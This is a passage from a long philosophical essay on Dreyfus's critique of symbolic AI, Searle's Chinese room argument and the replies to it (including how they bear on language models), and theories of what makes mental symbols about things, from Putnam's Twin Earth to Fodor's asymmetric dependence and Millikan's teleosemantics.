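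Lenat did not plan to give Cyc a body. The programme's makers argued that it did not need one, citing Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille, yet she had gained common sense from books that people read to her. Dreyfus answered that Madeleine had feelings, a body that could move around in the world, and long practice in talking to people. That is fair, but it requires much less of a body than a carpenter's skill with his hands. Brey distinguishes needing a body to *have* intelligence from needing one to *develop* it, and finds Dreyfus unclear about which he meant.

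Cyc continued for decades after its original deadline and found some commercial uses. Lenat had hoped it would become able to learn most of what it needed by reading, but it did not.

### Knowing how

By the late 1970s Dreyfus thought that common sense was largely skill, and that researchers were wrong to treat it as a store of beliefs. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whom Dreyfus had quoted in 1965, called such knowledge *tacit* because people who have it can't fully put it into words. But a critic could still say that a skill is a set of rules that a person has stopped noticing.

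Stuart Dreyfus gave the reply, which the brothers developed in *Mind Over Machine* (1986). A beginner at chess does follow rules, such as those for controlling the centre or counting the value of the pieces. With some experience she begins to see features that depend on the whole position, such as a weakness on the king's side. A competent player chooses a goal and looks for what is relevant to it, and a proficient one sees at a glance what matters. An expert usually just sees the move. The AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum maintained that people who once learned a rule for tying their shoelaces must still be following it unconsciously. Dreyfus thought this was like saying that cyclists ride with invisible training wheels.

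This is a plausible account of what it is like to get better at chess, but it is weaker evidence about what goes on in the player's brain. Papert had made this point years earlier by remarking that his view of a clear blue sky contains no trace of the separate cells in his retina. Dreyfus came to see that he needed to say what the brain could be doing instead of following rules. The brothers first suggested that it might store something like holograms of past situations, an idea he later admitted was unconvincing. When neural networks became popular again in the 1980s, Dreyfus was delighted to have an alternative to rules that worked, at least on small problems.

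### The charge of impossibility

Papert's memo is rude, and much of it is about whether Dreyfus had treated Simon fairly. Its best criticism is that Dreyfus failed to separate three claims: that computers have some limit, that progress in AI had stalled, and that the limit lay just beyond what programs could already do. Evidence for a stall is weak evidence for a limit. Papert complained that Dreyfus treated difficulties Newell and Simon had reported in particular programs as obstacles for all possible programs. Dreyfus also ignored the size of the machines. Papert wrote that Dreyfus's theory of computation had no number between "twenty" and "enormous", though a computer with a million times the capacity might do better.

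Papert also enjoyed reporting that MacHack, a chess program written at MIT, had beaten Dreyfus himself. The game showed that programs had improved since the ten-year-old's victory, but not that they would keep improving until they beat masters. Williams found both games uninteresting and criticized Dreyfus's argument instead. He wrote that saying machines can't tell the essential from the inessential mostly repeats the claim that they can't solve hard problems, because making that distinction is a large part of solving one. And if Dreyfus meant the *experience* of seeing a position fall into place, he had not shown that a machine needs it.

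The charge is fair to Dreyfus's more confident passages. In 1965 he called some lines of work "doomed to failure", and by 1992 he conceded that nobody had proved symbolic AI impossible. But he did not only extrapolate from slow progress, because his arguments about rules and relevance gave a reason to expect it. Papert made a similar leap. Dreyfus and Dreyfus recount that Papert and Minsky proved in 1969 that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections cannot do certain simple tasks, and then guessed that adding layers would be "sterile". Later networks with many layers showed that this guess was wrong.

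### What later programs settled

Dreyfus was largely right about hand-written programs. In 1967 Minsky expected the problem of creating AI to be substantially solved within a generation, but in 1982 he called it one of the hardest that science had ever undertaken. Symbolic methods still work well where people can state the facts and rules completely, as in checking a proof, but nobody has achieved general common sense with them by adding more facts.

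Dreyfus was wrong about chess. He wrote in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot", because any method of narrowing the search would sometimes discard the winning move. He called this only a practical objection, since chess is finite, but he expected it to hold. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, about thirty years later than Simon had predicted. Papert had been right to ask about bigger machines, since Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second. It evaluated them using criteria that its programmers had largely designed by hand.

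The later program AlphaZero poses more of a problem for both sides. It learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself, and it used a neural network to choose which moves to examine, so it searched far fewer positions than conventional programs did. This selectivity looks much like that of the player who notices the rook. Dreyfus was right that selective attention is a powerful way to play but wrong that a digital computer could not have it.

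Dreyfus also listed natural-language translation among the tasks for which no kind of program would be enough. He borrowed an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation, who claimed that no imaginable program could correctly translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child looking for his toy box. The reader has to know that a toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen, and Bar-Hillel thought it hopeless to give a computer all the knowledge of this kind that people have. Dreyfus expected progress to require "computers of an entirely different sort". Neural networks running on digital computers now handle such sentences routinely after training on huge amounts of text, without anyone having to write down the sizes of pens and toy boxes.

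## The Chinese room and the replies to it, 1980–2026

Dreyfus based his case on what computers would fail to do, so a program that succeeded could prove him wrong. John Searle, his colleague at Berkeley, instead supposed that programmers had already written a program whose answers in Chinese were as good as a native speaker's, and argued that a computer running it would still understand no Chinese.

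### The man in the room

Searle argued against the claim that SAM, Schank's restaurant program, understood the stories it was given. He chose SAM because he knew it best, but he meant his argument to cover every other program too, including Winograd's SHRDLU.

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, which he can't tell apart from Japanese or meaningless squiggles. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for connecting its symbols to those in the first, and a third batch, with rules for handing certain symbols back. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a "script", the second a "story", the third "questions", and the symbols he hands back "answers".

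After a while he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that his answers look like a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories in English, and he answers questions about those just as well. But he knows that the English story is about a man and a burned hamburger, whereas he has no idea that the Chinese one is about anything. He has everything that a computer running the program has, so Searle concluded that the computer doesn't understand the Chinese story either.

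Schank's group also thought that the program helped explain how people understand stories. Searle admitted that he hadn't shown this to be false, only that nobody had given any reason to believe it. So even if his argument works, following a program might still be part of understanding.

The journal that published Searle's paper in 1980 printed it with 27 commentaries and his responses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by 1991 the computer scientist Pat Hayes had defined cognitive science as the ongoing project of refuting Searle.

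### Mills, stadiums and telephones

In his *Monadology* of 1714, the philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Leibniz had already imagined a machine that could think and perceive, enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as if into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing against one another but nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception can't belong to a machine.

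In a 1961 Soviet short story by Anatoly Mickevich, writing as A. Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. In 1978 the American philosopher Ned Block imagined a similar arrangement involving the whole population of China. Each citizen has a list of people to call when the phone rings, and the pattern of calls copies the pattern of firing among the neurons of someone in pain. If functionalism is true, the nation should then be in pain even if every citizen is comfortable, which Block found hard to believe.

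These examples are flawed because nobody knows what it would be like, if anything, to be a mill or a nation. The philosopher David Cole illustrates this by imagining that each of his own neurons is conscious. None of the neurons understands English, and they would find it absurd that squirting chemicals at one another could produce somebody who does. Searle improved on these examples by putting a person in the machine's place, because a person can report whether he understands.

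### Two arguments

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the basic argument as a *reductio*, an argument that refutes a view by deriving something false from it:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for conversing fluently in Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
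3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The Chinese room is meant to support premise 2. The conclusion follows only if Searle himself is the system premise 1 describes, and most of the early replies deny that he is.

Searle (1984), in *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, one of his Reith Lectures for the BBC, gave a more general argument. Its core, slightly reordered, is:

1. Programs are entirely defined by their formal, or syntactic, structure.
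2. Minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.
4. Therefore no program is by itself sufficient for a mind.

Searle took the first premise to be true by definition and the second to be obvious, since anyone who wishes for a cold beer is wishing for *something*. The room supports the third, but he also called that premise a conceptual truth and said the point of the room was to remind people of something they already knew. If he is right, the room only illustrates the premise, and it hardly matters who in the room understands what. But if the premise needs evidence, the case for it depends on whether the story about the room is sound.

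David Chalmers has parodied the argument by reasoning that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. But a cook who follows a recipe does produce a cake, even though the recipe alone makes nothing. Similarly, the question is whether a computer running the program understands Chinese, not whether the printed program does, and a running computer is a physical thing with causes and effects.

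Searle could reply that the cook also needs flour. He thought a computer's other physical properties were irrelevant to strong AI, because the same program could run on entirely different materials. So the parody shows that a running program is more than syntax, but leaves open whether understanding is like a cake, which needs particular ingredients, or like chess, which people can play with pieces made of anything.

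### Does the whole system understand?

The most common reply is that the man is only part of a system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. The system also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. Searle was embarrassed to have to answer this, because he found it absurd that combining a person who doesn't understand Chinese with some bits of paper could produce something that does.

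Searle answered by having the man memorise the rulebook and do all the calculations in his head. The man can then leave the room and work outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, so Searle argued that if he doesn't understand Chinese, the system can't either.

The philosopher Jack Copeland rejects this last step. Parts of a person's brain may solve tensor equations so that she can catch a cricket ball, although she couldn't solve one herself. Similarly, something inside the man might understand Chinese although he does not. Searle asked what reason anyone had to believe this apart from the good answers, since the dispute is over whether good answers are enough. That is a fair question for someone who claims to know that the system understands. But Searle claimed to know that the system doesn't understand, and the man's memorising the book doesn't establish that.

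Searle also objected that the systems reply would imply that minds are everywhere. He argued that his stomach processes information at some level of description, so it too would have to understand things. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had already written that a thermostat can have beliefs. Searle once asked him which ones, and McCarthy listed three: that it is too hot in here, too cold in here, and just right in here.

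McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, answered that he did not attribute beliefs to all machinery. He thought doing so was useful only where it was the best way to express what somebody knows about a system, as when a parent tells a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into turning off the furnace. The systems reply also doesn't imply that stomachs are intelligent. One can hold that a system which answers any question in Chinese understands Chinese without holding that everything with an input and an output understands something.

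### A second mind in the same head

McCarthy also distinguished the man who has memorised the rules, whom he called Mr. Hyde, from the process the man carries out, which he called Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy contended that Jekyll does, as long as the process meets certain other conditions for understanding.

Cole, the philosopher Tim Maudlin and others developed this idea, now known as the virtual mind reply. On this view, running the program could create a new mind that understands Chinese, distinct from both the man and the whole system, much as a character in a video game is distinct from the console. Cole imagines the conversation in more detail than Searle did. When the people outside ask in Chinese how tall the speaker is, what he had for breakfast or what he thinks of Mao, the answers do not describe Searle or express his memories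 or opinions. Cole argues that if anyone understands these questions, it is someone other than Searle.

Cole adds that one program might answer questions in both Chinese and Korean, with the answers in each language expressing different memories and including a denial of knowing the other language. A single man could carry it out. He can't be identical with two speakers who differ from each other, so Cole concludes that neither speaker is the man.

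These cases show that the man's ignorance is weak evidence about whether running the program creates understanding, but they don't show that it does. A novelist can write dialogue for two characters who share none of her opinions, and no one thinks either character understands anything. The virtual mind reply needs a further reason to think the speaker of the Chinese answers is more like a person than a character in a novel.

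The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could exist alongside the man's own mind without affecting his consciousness. But Roger Sperry's experiments on patients with surgically separated brain hemispheres suggest that one brain may support two centres of consciousness, only one of which controls speech. If a second mind is possible, the reductio fails, because premise 2 is only about Searle.

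### Copying the brain

Some of Searle's critics proposed replacing Schank's script with a program that simulates every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker as she reads a story. Searle found this an odd suggestion from supporters of strong AI, since they had claimed that nobody needs to know how the brain works to know how the mind works.

Searle answered by giving the man a set of water pipes. Each connection between pipes corresponds to a connection between neurons, and the program tells the man which valves to open. Once he has opened the right ones, the Chinese answer comes out at the far end. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. The pipes copy the pattern of the brain's activity, but in his view they lack the causal powers by which brains produce understanding.

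This answer gives up the room's advantage over Leibniz's mill, which was that the man inside could report whether he understood. Nobody expects him to understand Chinese just because he opens valves, so his report is of little use here. The argument is left with the feeling that plumbing can't understand. The inventor Ray Kurzweil points out that one could say the same about brains, which work by changing the concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves.

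Copeland also objects that if a man who simulates a neural network doesn't understand Chinese, it doesn't follow that the network doesn't. In the same way, a meteorologist can simulate a storm on paper and stay dry, but it doesn't follow that storms are dry. Searle can still insist that if the man and the network are running the same program, the program alone is not enough for understanding. But this more limited conclusion allows a particular machine to understand Chinese because of something else about it.

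Some critics replied that engineers would one day build devices with whatever causal powers understanding requires. Searle had no objection to this, except that it changed the subject from programs to any device that produces understanding.

### The luminous room

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, restated his case for *Scientific American*, and the same issue contained a response from the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but denied that he had shown why. They thought that his third premise was already doing 90 per cent of the work of his conclusion, and that it assumed the falsity of the very hypothesis that AI researchers were testing. To show how such a premise can mislead, they constructed a parallel argument against James Clerk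 Maxwell, who had proposed in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for luminance.
4. Therefore electricity and magnetism are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for light.

To support the third premise, an opponent of Maxwell imagines a man waving a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell's theory, this produces electromagnetic waves, so the room should be full of light, but it is pitch-black. The room is dark because the man moves the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about $10^{15}$. Maxwell could insist that the room contains a sort of light too feeble to see, but people in the 1860s would have laughed at him.

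Searle would answer that light has physical causes, whereas formal symbols, in his view, have no causal powers of their own beyond producing the next stage of the program. But Chalmers's point about recipes applies here too, because a running computer is as physical as a magnet.

I think there is a better reason to be cautious about the analogy.

Maxwell had calculated the speed of his waves, and the result was close to the measured speed of light. Nobody has a comparable theory connecting symbol processing with understanding. The luminous room shows that Searle can't treat the apparent lack of understanding in his own room as proof that symbol processing can't produce it, but it gives no reason to think that a faster or larger room would understand.

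The Churchlands doubted that hand-written programs would ever think, and put their hopes in networks modelled on the brain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle answered the case for networks by imagining a gymnasium full of English speakers, each following a small part of the instructions. He thought it obvious that they understood no Chinese, either individually or together. The Churchlands replied that no single neuron understands English, although the whole brain does.

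### How do we know about other people?

Some critics argued that Searle can judge whether other people understand anything only by their behaviour, and that a computer could in principle behave just as well, so he must either credit the computer with understanding or doubt that other people have it. Searle answered that his question was what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He argued that it can't be just running a program and giving the right output, because the room does both without any understanding.

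He also gave a reason for treating animals differently from computers. We can't make sense of what a dog does without supposing that it wants and believes things, and we can see that it has eyes, a nose and skin rather like ours. He accepted that people would find it irresistible to attribute wants and beliefs to a robot that behaved like a human. But he thought they would stop once they learned that a formal program explained everything it did. This conclusion follows only if something with a formal program can't also understand, which is what he was trying to prove.

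The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further problem about evolution. Natural selection works on behaviour, so if a creature without understanding could behave exactly like one with it, selection could never favour the one that understands, and it is puzzling that anybody does. This puzzle is less serious than it looks. Human blood carries oxygen with an iron compound and octopus blood with a copper one, but the iron isn't useless just because copper would also work. Likewise, understanding could be how brains produce intelligent behaviour, even if there are other ways to produce it.

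### Intuition and speed

Daniel Dennett called the room an "intuition pump", a story designed to produce a gut reaction. The psychologist Steven Pinker cites a science fiction story in which aliens can't believe that humans think, because human heads are full of meat. The aliens are wrong, and our reaction to the room may be no more reliable.

Even the man's report about himself is open to question. Larry Hauser accuses Searle of inferring "I understand nothing" from "it seems to me that I understand nothing". People usually know whether they understand a language, but the man might understand Chinese unconsciously. That is hard to accept if he can't pick out a hamburger when someone asks for one in Chinese. A more plausible objection is that we can learn little from his report about anything else in the room.

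Part of the problem may be that people imagine the room at the wrong scale. Suppose the rulebook is a language model with 100 billion weights and uses each weight once per token. Each use takes one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about $2 \times 10^{11}$ steps. Working at one step a second without sleep, the man would need about 6,300 years to produce one token. A short question and answer totalling 50 tokens would take him over 300,000 years, which is roughly how long our species has existed. At 500 weights to a page, his rulebook would fill 200 million pages.

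Dennett thinks speed matters, because a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to respond isn't intelligent in any practical sense. Maudlin disagrees, arguing that if we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages. Searle also said that speed was irrelevant, and on this point he seems to be right, because slowing down a calculation doesn't change what is being calculated.

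But speed does affect how much we should trust our reaction. A computer that generates 50 tokens a second performs $10^{13}$ steps a second, so the man is slower by a factor of $10^{13}$, which is not far short of the figure for the Churchlands' magnet. Searle's answer to the systems reply is even harder to imagine, because a man who could memorise 200 million pages and do 300,000 years of arithmetic in his head would be so unlike us that it is difficult to say what he would understand.

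### Tables and rules

Searle's talk of "squiggles" and "squoggles" also suggests a book that lists every question with its answer beside it, which computer scientists call a lookup table. In 1981 Block described a machine of this kind that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would pass Turing's test, yet it seems clear that it would understand nothing, since it only finds the right entry and copies it out.

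Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, argues that Searle's rulebook can't be a table that lists a reply to every possible input. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10{,}000^{100} = 10^{400}$ possible strings of 100 words, whereas the observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. Someone could also ask a Chinese speaker to add any two numbers. A table of all the sums would need infinitely many entries, but a rule for adding digit by digit and carrying fits on a page and gives the right answer to sums its author never thought of.

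Choi turns this difference into a measure, $I = \log N / C$, where $N$ is the number of independent outputs a system can produce and $C$ is the length of its full description. A table with $m$ entries of $b$ bits each has $I = \log_2 m / (mb)$, which shrinks towards zero as the table grows. The description of an addition rule stays the same length however many sums the rule can do, so its $I$ grows without limit. Choi says that a system like the addition rule *knows* its domain, while the table has only memorised it.

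The argument from infinity is less decisive than the argument from size. No interrogator can ask infinitely many questions, so a large enough lookup table could pass any actual test, if there were enough space to store it. But Choi is right that a practical rulebook has to do more than match questions with answers, because the man must store intermediate results, combine them and keep track of the conversation. This makes it less obvious that the process in the room has nothing to do with understanding.

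Choi goes further and claims to refute the premise that syntax is insufficient for semantics, at least in domains where there is a definite right answer. He defines meaning in such a domain as a selection and ordering of functions that gives correct outputs. Searle would not accept this definition, since he said that an adding machine understands exactly nothing, even though it can handle sums that nobody has listed.

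### A rulebook nobody wrote

In Searle's story, programmers write the rules, so it was natural for him to say that any meaning in the computer's symbols came from the people who programmed it and those who used it. But no one writes the rules of a language model. Engineers who speak no Chinese could train one on Chinese text, so its apparent grasp of Chinese would not come from their understanding. Searle would have to trace it to the millions of people who wrote the text, or to those who read the answers.

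The author Robert Wright finds it remarkable that a model that becomes good at predicting words ends up with a representation of their meanings in its internal mathematics. In a conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he says that the symbols are gibberish to the model at first and that nobody tells it what any of them mean. Wright compares training with natural selection because both preserve changes that improve performance, although the changes in training are not random. Evolution produced brains that understand things without anyone writing down what their states should mean, and he thinks that training recreates some of what evolution built.

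The comparison undermines the idea that a machine's states can have only the meaning its makers put there, but it doesn't affect the reductio. The man could also work through the trained network's calculations by hand. He would spend nearly all his time multiplying numbers and would hardly see a Chinese character, so a Chinese speaker looking over his shoulder would find the pages as meaningless as he did. Searle could also say that evolution gave brains the right causal powers, whereas training produces only another program.

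Some of Searle's critics had exempted neural networks from his argument long before language models. In 1991 Andy Clark agreed that a computer running Schank's program knows nothing about restaurants, but thought Searle was wrong to extend this to every computational model. Clark held that a brain matters for its flexible, fine-grained organisation, which Schank's program lacked and a network might have. If Clark is right, the man in the original room was following the wrong sort of program, and we can conclude little about other sorts from his ignorance.

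### When programs pass for human

As late as 2001, the computer scientist Robert Damper dismissed the Chinese room because no program came close to passing for a Chinese speaker. He thought nobody could learn anything from such science fiction. Some language models have since passed for human in typed conversation, so critics can no longer dismiss the thought experiment on these grounds.

The change is awkward for people who took conversation as the standard for understanding. In 2002 Kurzweil agreed with Searle that existing computers didn't understand language, citing their inability to hold a convincing dialogue. But he also held that a machine that appeared to understand Chinese would really understand it. By that standard, some chatbots now understand Chinese. Anyone who denies this must require more than good conversation, and to that extent agrees with Searle about Turing's test.

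Schank came closer to Searle's view. By 2015 he held that no computer can "understand when you tell it something", and that IBM's Watson, which had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, didn't know what it was saying. The philosopher Terry Horgan defended Searle's conclusion in 2013, arguing that original intentionality requires conscious experience. Dennett thought that this confused having meaningful states with being aware of their meaning. When Searle died in 2025, philosophers still disagreed about whether his argument was sound.

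The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if machines come to use language as well as people in every context, "real" understanding will make no difference to anything we use language for. That would follow if understanding could show up only in conversation. But people can also examine how a program produces its answers. Block's table could give the same answers as a Chinese speaker, and the way it produced them would still give us good reason to deny that it understood them.

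### Which argument survives?

The most modest version of Searle's argument is that good answers don't prove understanding. None of the replies refutes this without assuming that understanding is just behaviour, which Block's table makes hard to believe. In the more ambitious version, which made the room famous, Searle concludes that nothing in the room understands Chinese because the man doesn't. Even if there is no virtual mind, this version fails against the virtual mind reply, because Searle never ruled one out.

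The 1984 argument doesn't depend on the man in the room. It survives the systems reply, the virtual mind reply and the complaint about speed, because Searle can deny that *any* mind gets meaning from syntax alone. But it needs the premise that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics, and the Churchlands were right that the room can't establish this. The premise also doesn't settle much about actual computers, which have physical causes and effects as well as syntax. To know whether those causes and effects could give a computer's symbols a meaning of their own, we would need to know how anything comes to mean something.

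## What makes a symbol about something, 1980–1995

Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen or eaten one. Schank's computer had done neither. Some researchers at Yale suggested putting a computer inside a robot, with a television camera for eyes and motors to move its arms and legs. The robot could then walk about, hammer nails, eat and drink, and they thought that, unlike Schank's computer, it would really understand.

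### The man in the robot

Searle answered this *robot reply* by putting the man from the Chinese room inside the robot. The man still receives Chinese symbols and hands others back. He doesn't know that some of the incoming symbols now come from the camera, or that some of those he hands back move the robot's legs. When a hamburger is in front of the camera, he gets another string of symbols to look up, so he is no closer to knowing what any of them stand for.

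Searle also pointed out that the robot reply gives up part of strong AI. If a computer needs the right connections to its surroundings to understand, running a program alone isn't enough. Some supporters of the reply accept this. Tim Crane wrote in *The Mechanical Mind* (1995) that meaning might begin to emerge once the outside world affected the room, and he agreed that this makes thinking more than symbol manipulation.

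But a program *together with* the right connections might still be enough. Jerry Fodor, one of the main developers of the computational theory of mind, argued this in *Searle on what only brains can do* (1980), a commentary on Searle's paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he agreed that running the same program as the brain doesn't suffice for having beliefs. But he thought that connections passing through a man in the robot's head were the wrong ones, and that Searle had concluded from one bad connection that no connection would do. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right ones were.

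This is logically correct. If a lamp stays dark when someone ties it to a battery with string, it doesn't follow that nothing would light it. But the man passes on everything a chip would, and the robot behaves the same either way, so Fodor still had to explain what was wrong with using the man. In 1991 he proposed that running a program requires each symbol to cause the next step directly, with nobody in between, which would mean the man isn't running the program. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism anyone had made of his argument, because Fodor gave no reason to believe it.

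Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist who defended Searle against the systems reply, had a better objection. A camera turns light into electrical signals, a physical process that nobody can carry out by looking up symbols in a book. The man therefore does only part of what the robot does. When he memorised the rulebook, he could at least claim to be the whole system. He can't claim that here, so his ignorance is weak evidence about the robot. To do everything the robot does, he would have to see through the robot's camera himself, and then he would see the hamburger.

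### Outside the head

Searle's test was to ask the man in the Chinese room what he understood. Hilary Putnam had argued in 1975 that what goes on in a speaker's head doesn't settle what his words are about. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers, which the inhabitants call "water", is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. In 1750, before anybody knew the chemistry, Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have been in the same state of mind when they said "water". Yet Putnam held that Oscar's word referred to H₂O and his double's to XYZ. If a traveller had given Oscar a glass of XYZ and he had called it water, he would have been wrong, although no test available then would have shown it.

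Putnam also said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He thought his word "elm" still referred to elms because he belonged to a community in which some people could tell the two apart. This is *externalism*, the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on causal, historical or social links outside the head.

Searle resisted it in his book *Intentionality* (1983), suggesting that Oscar has in mind something like "whatever has the same structure as the stuff I have been drinking". His double has a thought of the same form, but it is about a different liquid because he has been drinking something else. This deals with water fairly well, but it explains what one thought is about by relying on other thoughts, such as a thought about what one has been drinking, which must already be about something.

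In 1981 Putnam argued that conversing sensibly about apples doesn't show that a computer is referring to them. He first imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and hasn't drawn him, so resemblance isn't enough to make the trail a picture of him. Putnam then imagined a brain that has always floated in a vat, where a computer feeds its nerves the illusion of an ordinary life. The word "vat" may run through its mind, but it has never perceived a real vat, and Putnam concluded that it can't even wonder whether it is in one. He thought much the same of a conversing computer that has no sense organs. It would go on in the same way if every apple in the world disappeared, and he saw no more reason to think it was talking about apples than to think the ant had drawn Churchill.

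The vat case is different if the brain used to be in a body. If surgeons moved a woman's brain into a vat last night, her thoughts this morning could surely still be about the hamburgers she ate as a child. So a thinker doesn't need a *present* connection to a thing to think about it, and a robot that loses its camera might keep whatever meanings it had acquired.

Searle remarked that everyone's brain is in a vat, the skull, and receives only nerve impulses. He meant this as a point against Putnam, but it also raises a problem for his own answer to the robot reply. If a camera can give a robot only more symbols, then eyes give a brain only more impulses. Searle has to say that some other feature of the brain explains why it understands and the robot does not.

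### Can a frog be wrong?

Putnam's examples don't show which connections matter. A robot's hamburger symbol may be causally linked to hamburgers, but it is also linked to the camera lens, the light in the kitchen and the engineer who chose the symbol. In the 1980s several philosophers tried to explain which of these links makes a state about one thing and not another. They wanted an answer that didn't assume someone who already understood the symbol, and they often used a frog as their example.

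Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues reported in 1959 that certain nerve fibres from a frog's eye fire when a small dark object moves across its field of view. The frog then snaps at the object. This works well for catching flies, but a frog will starve among dead flies because they don't move, and it will snap at a lead pellet flicked past it. The signal may have meant "fly", in which case the frog was wrong about the pellet, or it may have meant only "small dark moving thing", in which case the frog was right. If we cannot say when the signal would be false, it is doubtful whether it is about anything.

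Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) contains the most exact proposal. A signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ when

$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1,$$

where $k$ is what the receiver already knows about $s$. In other words, the signal guarantees something that the receiver couldn't have been sure of without it. If people sometimes flick pellets past the frog, its signal doesn't guarantee a fly. At best it guarantees a small dark moving thing, and a pellet is one of those.

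If anything other than an $F$ can set off a signal, the signal never carries the information that there is an $F$. Information in this sense can't be false, so Dretske needed something else to explain false beliefs.

Fred Dretske first tried to explain what a symbol is about by appealing to learning. While a child is learning what a horse is, her parents make sure that only horses set off the symbol HORSE in her head. During the lessons the symbol therefore carries information about horses, and that settles what it is about. If a cow on a dark night sets it off later, she is wrong. Fodor objected that a cow on a dark night would have set it off during the lessons too. So the symbol only carried the information that there was a horse *or* a cow in bad light, and by that standard she has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

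Fodor's own solution, which he developed between 1987 and 1990, compares the two causal links. Put simply, a symbol is about horses if:

1. it is a law that horses cause the symbol, and
2. wherever something else causes it, that link depends on the link with horses, but the link with horses doesn't depend on that one.

A cow seen in the dark sets off the symbol HORSE only because horses set it off and the cow looks like one. If horses stopped setting it off, cows in the dark would stop too. But if street lamps kept people from mistaking cows for horses, horses would still set it off. Fodor called this *asymmetric dependence*.

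Flies set off the frog's signal only because they are small, dark and moving. Flies painted to match the background would not set it off, but pellets still would. Fodor accepted the conclusion that the signal is about small dark moving things, and that the frog therefore makes no mistake about the pellet.

That verdict is reasonable for frogs, but the same reasoning seems to imply that HORSE is about how horses look, sound and smell, since horses affect us only in these ways. Fodor answered that no particular look is essential. People can find out about a horse from a hoofprint, a whinny or a neighbour's remark, and what these have in common is the horse. This is promising, and it suggests why a robot with many independent ways of detecting hamburgers might do better than the frog. But Fodor doesn't explain *why* one link should depend on another. In people, the obvious explanation is that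 they intend to use "horse" only for horses and correct themselves when they see the cow more clearly, but a theory of meaning can't start from such intentions.

### What the detector is for

Ruth Millikan explained what a signal is about in terms of biological function. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts that pumped blood kept animals alive, and it still has that function when it fails. In her view, a signal is about whatever had to be the case for the parts that *use* it to do what natural selection kept them for. The frog's tongue and stomach use the signal to feed the frog, which has worked only when there was food in front of it. So the signal is about food, and the frog is wrong about the pellet.

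This approach, known as *teleosemantics*, allows a signal to be wrong most of the time. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive for safety. Even if nine slaps in ten are false alarms, the slap is still about danger, because the habit survived due to the slaps that warned of real danger.

Millikan's account allows for error but leaves some doubt about what counts as one. Fodor pointed out that where nearly all small dark moving things are flies, a frog that snaps at small dark moving things eats as well as one that snaps at flies, so natural selection can't have favoured either description. Millikan says the frog's signal is about food, because food explains why snapping benefited frogs. Karen Neander argued in 1995 that it is about small dark moving things, since these are what the frog's visual system can detect, and a biologist would call a frog's eyes defective if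 they missed them. Both accounts rest on biological functions, but they differ on whether a frog is mistaken when it snaps at a small dark moving thing that isn't food. Perhaps the frog's signal isn't precise enough for the question to have an answer.

A harder case for Millikan came from Donald Davidson, who imagined in 1987 that lightning strikes a swamp, destroys him and by coincidence turns a dead tree into his exact physical replica. This Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy. Davidson denied that it could recognise the friends, as it had never met them, or mean anything by the word "house", as it had never learned the word. On Millikan's theory, no part of Swampman has a function, not even its heart that of pumping blood, because none of it has a history of selection.

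Many philosophers find this incredible. If Swampman asks for a hamburger, sends it back because it is burned and enjoys the next one, it seems perverse to deny that he was thinking about hamburgers. Millikan can answer that she is explaining what representation is in actual animals, and that a creature created by lightning is no more a counterexample to her theory than XYZ is to the chemistry of water. Fodor doesn't need this answer because his conditions concern what would cause what *now*, so Swampman could think about hamburgers from his first moment.

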